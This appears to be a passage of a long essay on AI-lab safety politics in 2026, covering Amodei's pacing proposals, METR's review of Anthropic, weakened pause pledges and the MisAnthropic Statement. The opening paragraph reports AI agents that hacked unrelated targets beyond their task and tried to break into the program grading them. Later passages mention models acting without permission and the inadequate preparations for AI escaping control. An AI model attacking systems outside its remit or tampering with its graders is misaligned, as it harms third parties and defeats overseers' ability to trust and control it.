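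The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, the agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to break into the program that was grading their performance. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He said milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

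His plan had three steps, each with different conditions attached.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with roughly an employee's access check each lab's safety practices and report incidents | Each company; Anthropic committed itself at once |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | All those labs, with government support because some agreements are legally difficult |
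| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance | Governments |

Only the first step was unconditional, and it doesn't slow anything by itself. Amodei valued it because it would let evaluators confirm that a company was keeping a promise to slow down. The second step limits speed, but it depends on competitors and governments. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that coordinated pacing should preserve the labs' commercial advantage and America's lead.

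Amodei told CNN the next day, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agree about the danger and about the value of deals between American labs. Coxon had been optimistic about such deals because he thought the Hugging Face attack had made them easier to reach. But he feared a global race and suggested that preventing it might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which Amodei's definition of pacing excludes. Coxon also wrote that entering the final stretch towards superintelligence is a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", whereas Amodei's first step left Anthropic in charge of its own pace, with evaluators watching.

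Amodei also argued in the essay that a pause, which he had opposed in 2023, "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called today's models a "gold mine" and thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

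This point is fair for laboratory experiments but weaker for governance. The 2023 letter proposed using the pause to set up shared safety rules and outside auditors, which people could have started doing regardless of how capable the models were. Three years later, Amodei signed a statement saying that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI.

### How the rivals and the president responded

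Altman agreed within hours. He said that the need to pace the frontier had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks and that his company would also admit independent evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk, whose AI business is now called SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*), so he has some interest in the company doing well. Hassabis thought the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, 2026, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He had himself proposed a standards body in July and raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown.

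Of the three, Altman was the only one who added a commitment, and it was to the step that leaves a lab's speed alone.

President Trump rejected the idea almost immediately. Grech (2026) recounts in *Dario Is Right* that Trump first said pacing would hand China an advantage, then on 14 September called the premise a "sick conspiracy". By Grech's account, neither Altman nor Musk had defended the idea three days later. The administration's position softened afterwards, or at least became less consistent. By the end of November, Amodei could cite a White House accord on superintelligence that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, and a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

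### Why a lab that wants to slow down may keep racing

The heads of four rival companies may agree that AI is moving too fast, but a lab that stops alone gives its rivals the lead. Stanciuc describes this trap, which Steven Adler had also pointed out after leaving OpenAI. Quartz summarised Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in similar terms, saying that the prize is so great that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it.

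The table illustrates the trap with a lab and one rival, each of which can slow down or race. It scores the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), for a lab that mainly fears a catastrophe and for one that mainly wants to win.

| Outcome | Score for a fearful lab | Score for an ambitious lab |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 3 |
| It races while the rival slows down | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
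| It slows down while the rival races | 1 | 1 |

The fearful lab does best by copying its rival. If the rival slows down, slowing down scores 4 and racing scores 3. If the rival races, racing scores 2 and slowing down scores 1. With these scores, the lab will slow down whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game because the players would slow down if they trusted each other. The ambitious lab is in a prisoner's dilemma. It scores one point more by racing whatever the rival does, so reassurance about the rival won't make it slow down.

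The two kinds of lab therefore need different remedies. Embedded evaluators could be enough for two fearful labs, because each would learn that the other had slowed down. An ambitious lab needs a penalty, such as a two-point fine for racing. Racing would then score 2 instead of 4 against a slow rival, and 0 instead of 2 against a fast one, so slowing down would be the better choice in both cases.

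More competitors make the problem much harder. Suppose a fearful lab has five rivals, each 80% likely to slow down, and one defector would break the agreement. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that all five cooperate is only about 33%, so the lab races. If each rival is 90% likely to slow down, the chance rises to 59% and the lab slows down.

Both kinds of lab prefer slowing down together to racing together, so an ambitious chief executive can sincerely ask for a slowdown that binds everybody. Signing the July statement or posting agreement with Amodei is therefore poor evidence of which kind of lab a chief executive runs. Continuing to race is also poor evidence, because both kinds race when they expect others to.

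The example also shows that a race can continue with little ideology. Neither column mentions posthumans or the far future, and a company with no interest in either could have the same scores. But real labs can influence their own scores in ways the table leaves out. Coxon's description of Anthropic suggests one way. A lab convinced that its rivals are reckless will think slowing down alone is bad for the world as well as for itself. That belief is very convenient for the people who hold it, because it lets them race with a clear conscience.

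### What the companies did

A lab that slows down while its rivals race gets the worst score in both columns, so unilateral acts should reveal more than public statements, provided the lab really gives something up.

OpenAI's record over these months is mixed. In August it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, Berkowitz reports. By early September both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents in which their models had acted without permission. Yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a new model significantly more powerful than Astra, by then its most capable released model. The pause may have covered only some of OpenAI's training, but if so, the company did not slow down much overall.

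Holding back a finished model wouldn't necessarily slow research either. It would protect the public from that model, but the company could still use the model to build the next one.

Anthropic went public in mid-November at $83 a share. Less than two weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed that American law require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole.

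A company that withholds a model from release can still use it to improve future models, and Amodei's speed limit is meant to address this. After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it that way, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wanted to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human involvement or understanding. Companies could still use AI for routine jobs such as writing code that filters data.

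Amodei also announced that Anthropic, acting alone, would try out a 14-day wait of this kind and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

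Eli Lifland, a forecaster at Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much these measures would delay two milestones (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The medians below are for a wait that applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
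|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposed law) | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

By the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland suspects is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can continue their research during the six weeks and then start the run with better methods.

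These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty that nobody has tested on a real pause. But the comparison is useful even if every number is off by a factor of three, because the measure that sounds like the biggest sacrifice seems to slow AI the least. The delay may still be worth having for its stated purpose, since six weeks may be enough to make models considerably harder to steal, and anyone who stole one would have made no promises about pacing.

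Investors didn't seem to mind the essay. Parekh (2026), relaying a Reuters report in the newsletter post *AI*, says Anthropic's shares had dipped below the offering price the week before but were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading after it appeared. One morning's trading can have many causes, and investors may like a careful company. Still, the rise is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic had just made a painful commercial sacrifice.

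### The charge that the calls are not serious

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that the September essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". The political scientist Dave Karpf granted that Amodei was sincere but argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's concern came second to commercial ambition, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thought that every proposal in the essay benefited Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way.

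The last point had some precedent, because in February Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause. A general slowdown would also suit the company in one respect, since it would tend to keep the competitors in their current order, and Karpf thought Anthropic was winning.

The later waiting period fits his theory less well. It applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so the leading lab would be the first to wait. In November, Amodei also asked that states remain free to pass stricter rules and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. A company that merely wanted a favourable law would have little reason to make those requests.

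The stock offering is similarly ambiguous. A listing gives a company money to race with and shareholders who expect growth. But by the reasoning in the payoff table, even a lab that wanted to slow down would keep raising money until it trusted its rivals to slow down too. So the offering shows that Anthropic was still in the race, which Amodei never denied, but not whether he would welcome a binding limit.

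Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is more practical. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replied that those supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose ruinous fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator who sits among its staff, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If people invested in Anthropic pay the evaluators similar salaries instead, the evaluators are hardly independent. He likened the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

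By November, Amodei wanted the law to require all frontier companies to admit evaluators, and to let the government block the sale or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This is very different from the self-regulation Karpf accused him of wanting. A law would not by itself settle who pays the evaluators or stop them from taking jobs at the companies they inspect, though a public agency could at least pay them with public money.

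paddo made the simplest complaint, that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". When the post appeared on 13 September that was nearly true. It became less true by the end of the year, but all the measures the companies adopted alone were smaller than the ones they wanted the government to impose. Anthropic's 14 days are between a sixth and a quarter of the wait that Amodei would put into law.

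### What still divides researchers from leaders

Lifland supports much of Amodei's programme, including the risk assessments, testing and evaluators, but disagrees with him about whether to stop AI development. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and careful developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about the last point. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

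Lifland and Amodei would both build AI rather than let China win, but Lifland would try a pause first. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development, as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei would never start a pause while he believed careful development was possible.

The underlying disagreement is about how long a slowdown would need to be. Amodei thought in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on the safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a domestic law is not enough and that the world probably needs a treaty. If one or two years were enough, tighter controls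 on chip exports might provide them. The dispute therefore depends on how hard alignment is. MIRI and the labs disagree about the same question, although Lifland's demands are milder than MIRI's.

They also differ over what to limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. Lifland thinks risk assessment is still too poor to determine when that condition is met without contested judgement calls. He prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, which would mean measuring how much computing a company has used instead of arguing about how dangerous a model is.

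Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether a careful lab should be at the front. Amodei defends Anthropic's position with what he calls the race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting story but objects that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the gain in safety practices does not justify the race to superintelligence. Because Amodei says a company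 can still raise others' standards from second place, Mowshowitz sees less reason for it to insist on being first.

Safety researchers and executives don't fall neatly on opposite sides of these disputes. Hubinger, a safety researcher, thinks the risk exceeds 10% and that his company has no plan for superintelligence, but he still works there. Coxon, who trained models, thought it irresponsible to carry on. The disputes also aren't about whether anyone wants a posthuman future. Amodei's stated hopes in September were cures for most major diseases, faster economic growth and a revival of democracy, and Lifland wants to hold back dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Both expect someone to build superhuman AI eventually, but they disagree about how many years of work should come first.

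## Safety organizations' criticism of the labs' conduct

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause, and since late 2024 it has also graded them on safety. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators from published policies, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

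| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

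Every company did badly in the last column, which covers preparations for AI that could escape human control, and the panel called their efforts "entirely inadequate". Much of the research the companies rely on is meant to catch a misbehaving model by studying its internal workings or reading its written reasoning, and reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention".

Anthropic came first because it did much better outside existential safety, averaging a B minus in the other five categories. In an overall grade, openness and good corporate governance can make up for having no adequate plan to control superhuman AI. That may suit someone choosing between employers, but not someone who thinks that failing to control such AI would kill everybody.

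The Future of Life Institute also recommends improvements to each company. It wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the company's safety advisers, xAI to build a substantial safety team, and Anthropic to replace vague danger thresholds with measurable ones.

The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral examiner. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, according to its own announcements, and two of its seven reviewers, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, have long warned about human extinction from AI. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell how much the strictest reviewers lowered the scores. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because a harsh reviewer would tend to mark every lab down.

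### The OpenAI Files and the fight over OpenAI's restructuring

Other campaigns targeted a single company, which for years was usually OpenAI. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely escaped such criticism until then.

The main dispute over OpenAI in 2025 was about who would control it. A nonprofit board had governed its commercial arm since 2019, and OpenAI had capped investors' returns, limiting the first investors to 100 times their investment. In December 2024 the company proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. In April 2025, a group that included former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and the Nobel economist Oliver Hart asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, argued that the nonprofit's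 control protected OpenAI's legal duty to put its mission before profit.

OpenAI partly gave way in May 2025, saying that its nonprofit would stay in control. The critics weren't satisfied, because the company still planned to remove the profit cap. In June, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, an online archive of documented concerns about the restructuring, Sam Altman's honesty, conflicts of interest and the company's treatment of safety. The groups assumed that some company would lead the race to AGI, and argued that those in the lead should meet exceptionally high standards.

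OpenAI later subpoenaed several of its nonprofit critics, including the Midas Project, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. It wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said Musk was not.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its board, and the attorneys general required that a safety committee keep the power to halt the release of a model. This was more than OpenAI had first offered, but the committee's power does not cover research inside the company.

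Some of these critics clearly feared superhuman AI. Their demands would have made OpenAI answer to a charity while it competed, and perhaps made it more likely to keep its charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was close to AGI, but would not have ended the competition. The campaign therefore shows that people in and around the safety field distrusted one lab's owners and managers, but it provides little evidence about whether they wanted frontier development to continue.

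### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, and Anthropic publishes risk reports under it. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

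Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) listed an update to this threshold among its changes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's public position that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below a factor of two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

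The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it was misleading, because nobody can measure the speed of research finely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and readers would have imagined a comfortable margin. METR thought "roughly two" would have told them more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

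This was METR's second such complaint. The first was in May, when METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. At the time, METR expected the company to revise the text.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

On the same day, METR also published a study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving by October. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined benchmark scores, training data on unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received permission to try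 the unreleased models itself.

That was much better access than METR's reviewers had a few weeks earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other, similarly plausible assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 on the same data. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated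 its models' abilities or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

In informal Slack polls, employees reported a far larger effect, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. Even people who code twelve times faster may still be held up for days by a training run.

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall rate has doubled, research would be running at 1.2 times the old rate without the extra help from AI, so AI would account for a factor of about 1.7. On that reading, even the October figure need not contradict Anthropic's August claim about AI's contribution. The two figures measure slightly different things, a difference that Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026)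 and other news reports had little room to explain.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

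Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and useful to other labs. Both reasons are plausible, because a method for doubling the speed of AI research would be very valuable to Anthropic's competitors and would make the race worse if everybody had it. Since the redactions serve both the company's commercial interest and its stated safety interest, outsiders can't infer much about its motives from them.

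A government could read the evidence without publishing it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for giving METR access and backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena would also help with the problem Dave Karpf raised about embedded evaluators. Anthropic didn't employ METR, which resolved the part about pay, but Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

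Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

METR's work is real outside scrutiny that embarrassed Anthropic, but it contains no demand that the company slow down. A METR employee may privately want a halt, but Anthropic could satisfy METR's criticism by publishing a more accurate risk report.

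### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic made stronger commitments in the original version of the policy behind these reports. That version, adopted in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, each with its own security and deployment requirements. The company promised to stop training more powerful models if they were about to reach a level for which it didn't have safeguards ready. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did.

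Anthropic's promise to stop if it lacked the required protections had some practical effect. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company could not rule out that the model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, so it added the stricter protections for the next safety level. An employee who wanted money and engineers for such protections could point out that the company would have to stop without them. But the promise never caused a long public pause in training, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it when a great deal of money was at stake.

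In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. The third version of the policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put most of the demanding safeguards in the second category. The company promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It would still delay development, but only if its leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

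Anthropic gave several reasons. It had hoped in 2023 that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but most had not. Tests for dangerous abilities had given unclear results. Some planned safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a powerful state, were probably beyond any single company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the central argument was that a developer that paused alone would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk.

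This argument is hard to dismiss because a lab that slows down while its rivals race gets the worst result in the earlier payoff table, whether it fears catastrophe or wants to win. The old policy amounted to a promise to accept that result, and rivals may never have believed that promise.

The Center for AI Safety answered that looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives every company another reason to loosen its own. In the same payoff table, a fearful lab slows down if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If such a lab thought Anthropic was 60% likely to stop at a dangerous point before the February change, and 40% likely after it, the lab would have slowed down before but would race now, even though its values and its estimate of the danger haven't changed.

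This process began before Anthropic took part. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

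Making the promise depend on being ahead is also a problem. If only the leader has to stop, it can resume as soon as a rival catches up, which may take only a few months, and the labs behind it were never required to stop. Three companies with the same policy could all believe the danger was serious and still carry on, each sincerely thinking another was ahead.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected instead that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the mistakes and misuse of existing chatbots. Criminals had used Claude in fraud schemes and attempts to write malware. She thought the old promise covered the wrong dangers, so losing it mattered little. She saw the February change as the company dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer suited it, and called it "a strategic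 announcement to show that they're open for business".

In its index, the Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change and restore the promise. This is the only one of the institute's recommendations that could stop a lab.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence attack on the company. Its signers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to amass power.

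The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) criticises the gap between Anthropic's image and its conduct. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, the organisers complained that Anthropic had warned the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to shareholders as a core advantage, had dropped its unilateral pause commitments, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

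The complaint about self-improvement is the strongest of these. Anthropic openly pursues self-improving AI while warning about its dangers. Whether this is hypocrisy depends on whether Amodei, its chief executive, is right that a careful company near the front makes the others safer. Someone buying Anthropic's shares could reasonably want to know that the company is counting on a product he fears.

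Anthropic weakened its policy in February, but the signers are unfair to say it did so "quietly." The company announced the change and argued for it in public, and Khlaaf complained that the company was advertising its new position.

The record on lobbying is mixed. The best-known case is SB 1047, the California bill that Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked the senator who introduced the bill to remove most of the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After he weakened it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later the company endorsed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies. The Center for AI Safety's political arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, so the center's grievance came partly from its own stake in the bill. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has also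 advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

Twelve days later, Amodei repeated his general defence of the company in his second essay on pacing. Someone who accepts that whole defence could still object to the advertising.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expanded on this objection the day after the statement appeared. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he said he was unsure what a person should do if they couldn't stop the race but thought they could run it more safely. He was confident, however, that anyone who took on building superintelligence had an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seemed to require it. His main example was a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he called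 the chance of things going wrong "not all that high".

Amodei earlier estimated the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and few people would describe that chance of a plane crash as not very high. Soares's criticism is effective because readers can accept it without sharing MIRI's near-certainty of doom. Soares asks only that Amodei talk on television as though he believes his own estimate.

### Who signed it

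The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Their page names about ninety people. Hendrycks said they "disagree on almost everything", but he also said that some groups would not sign.

| Signer | What they want or believe about AI |
|---|---|
| Nate Soares, MIRI | A worldwide halt until someone knows how to align a superintelligence |
| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support |
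| Émile P. Torres | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Guillaume Verdon, founder of effective accelerationism | AI progress as fast as possible |
| Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face | AI models that anyone can download and adapt |
| Steven Pinker, Harvard psychologist | Fears of AI wiping out humanity are misplaced |

Soares and Verdon hold nearly opposite views. If Anthropic shut down tomorrow, Soares would want OpenAI and Google DeepMind to shut down too, whereas Verdon would presumably hope somebody else took up the work. Pinker could object that Anthropic talks about an apocalypse while asking for power and money, but he could hardly accuse it of bringing one on, since he has argued for years that intelligent machines need not want to dominate anyone.

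The wording made such a coalition possible. In the first sentence, the signers report what Anthropic warns about without saying whether the warning is true. Someone who thinks self-improving AI will kill everyone can read it as an accusation of recklessness, while someone who thinks the danger is invented can read it as an accusation of bad faith. Both can agree that the company shouldn't gather power in the name of the greater good. The signers don't ask Anthropic, or anyone else, to stop training models.

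Several signers also had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, now runs another AI company. Verdon's firm, Extropic, is developing AI chips, and tighter rules on frontier models could hurt Wolf's business. These interests don't make their criticism wrong, but they are another reason not to treat the signatures as opposition to the AI race.

Signing the same text doesn't show that people share an ideology, though Anthropic's critics have also used lists of signatories like this one to argue that AI's insiders are all one family. Torres once described doomers and accelerationists that way, and Soares and Verdon both signed this text. But Torres signed it too, as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist", a year after accusing Soares of hiding a wish for a posthuman future.

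The statement is good evidence that the safety organisations have broken with Anthropic, which came out of their movement and had been the lab closest to them. Tegmark's co-founder Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round in 2021. Five years later, Tegmark and the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told investors that the company was not safe. So did the founders of PauseAI and ControlAI, two groups that campaign against superintelligence, and Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher who had brought DeepMind the case for scaling up language models.

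The institute's leaders did not contradict their own index by signing, since it ranks Anthropic first but gives it only a C plus. Krueger, one of the reviewers, also signed.

### A safer race or no race

One way to sort these criticisms is to ask whether a lab could meet all of a critic's demands and still begin training a bigger model the next morning. OpenAI could have kept its nonprofit in charge and the profit cap in place and still trained a bigger model. Anthropic could have done the same after writing "roughly two" in August. On a narrow reading, Anthropic could even satisfy the MisAnthropic Statement by dropping its claims to be unusually safe and continuing its research, although nobody at MIRI would be pleased with that outcome.

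To comply with MIRI's treaty or the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a lab would have to stop developing frontier AI in pursuit of superintelligence. Those demands are evidence against the conduct claim. But someone who criticises one company's governance, honesty or test methods may still want a different company to win, as OpenAI's founders did when they criticised Google.

The same person or group can criticise both how labs conduct the race and the race itself. Tegmark's institute grades labs on their conduct and also asks governments to forbid what they are racing to build. Soares wants frontier development to end, but he also wants Amodei to answer a question plainly, which would be an improvement whether or not anybody stops. The smaller demand doesn't mean he has given up on the larger one. Only an organisation's boldest demand is evidence of what it ultimately wants, and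 METR and the Midas Project haven't made one like MIRI's.

Routine scrutiny may also help the companies. Müller and Spielkamp argued that safety work makes an AI company look responsible, and a top grade from one of the race's best-known opponents is good publicity. METR's presence at Anthropic let the company show that it had let outsiders in. But a company that wanted only publicity could have found more lenient reviewers. The index gave Anthropic a D plus for the danger the company talks about most, and METR found fault with two of its risk reports in six months.

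Asking labs to race more safely comes close to asking them not to race, as MIRI does, if the safety standard is strict enough. The index advises Anthropic to restore its unconditional promise to stop when its safeguards are inadequate. The index's reviewers already consider every company's preparations for losing control of AI inadequate. If Anthropic restored the promise, and those reviewers decided when it applied and held models to the same standard, Anthropic might have to stop at once.

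## How well the public opponents represent safety researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo plainly oppose the AI race, but someone who believes safety researchers share lab leaders' ideology could call them exceptions. The evidence suggests that most safety researchers would like AI to advance more slowly, a smaller group would stop it now, and few share MIRI's near-certainty of disaster. These judgements are rough because the survey respondents were mostly self-selected.

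### Surveys of AI researchers and effective altruists

| Date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | Should people develop AI "as quickly as possible"? | About 40% disagreed, 29% agreed |
| 2024 | Alignment researchers | Do you support pausing or slowing AI progress? | Most did |
| August 2025 | 39 effective altruists | Which of 21 policies is closest to your view? | 39% would pause now or never build AGI |
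| February 2026 | 59 people at a summit for safety leaders | How likely is extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100? | Median 25% |
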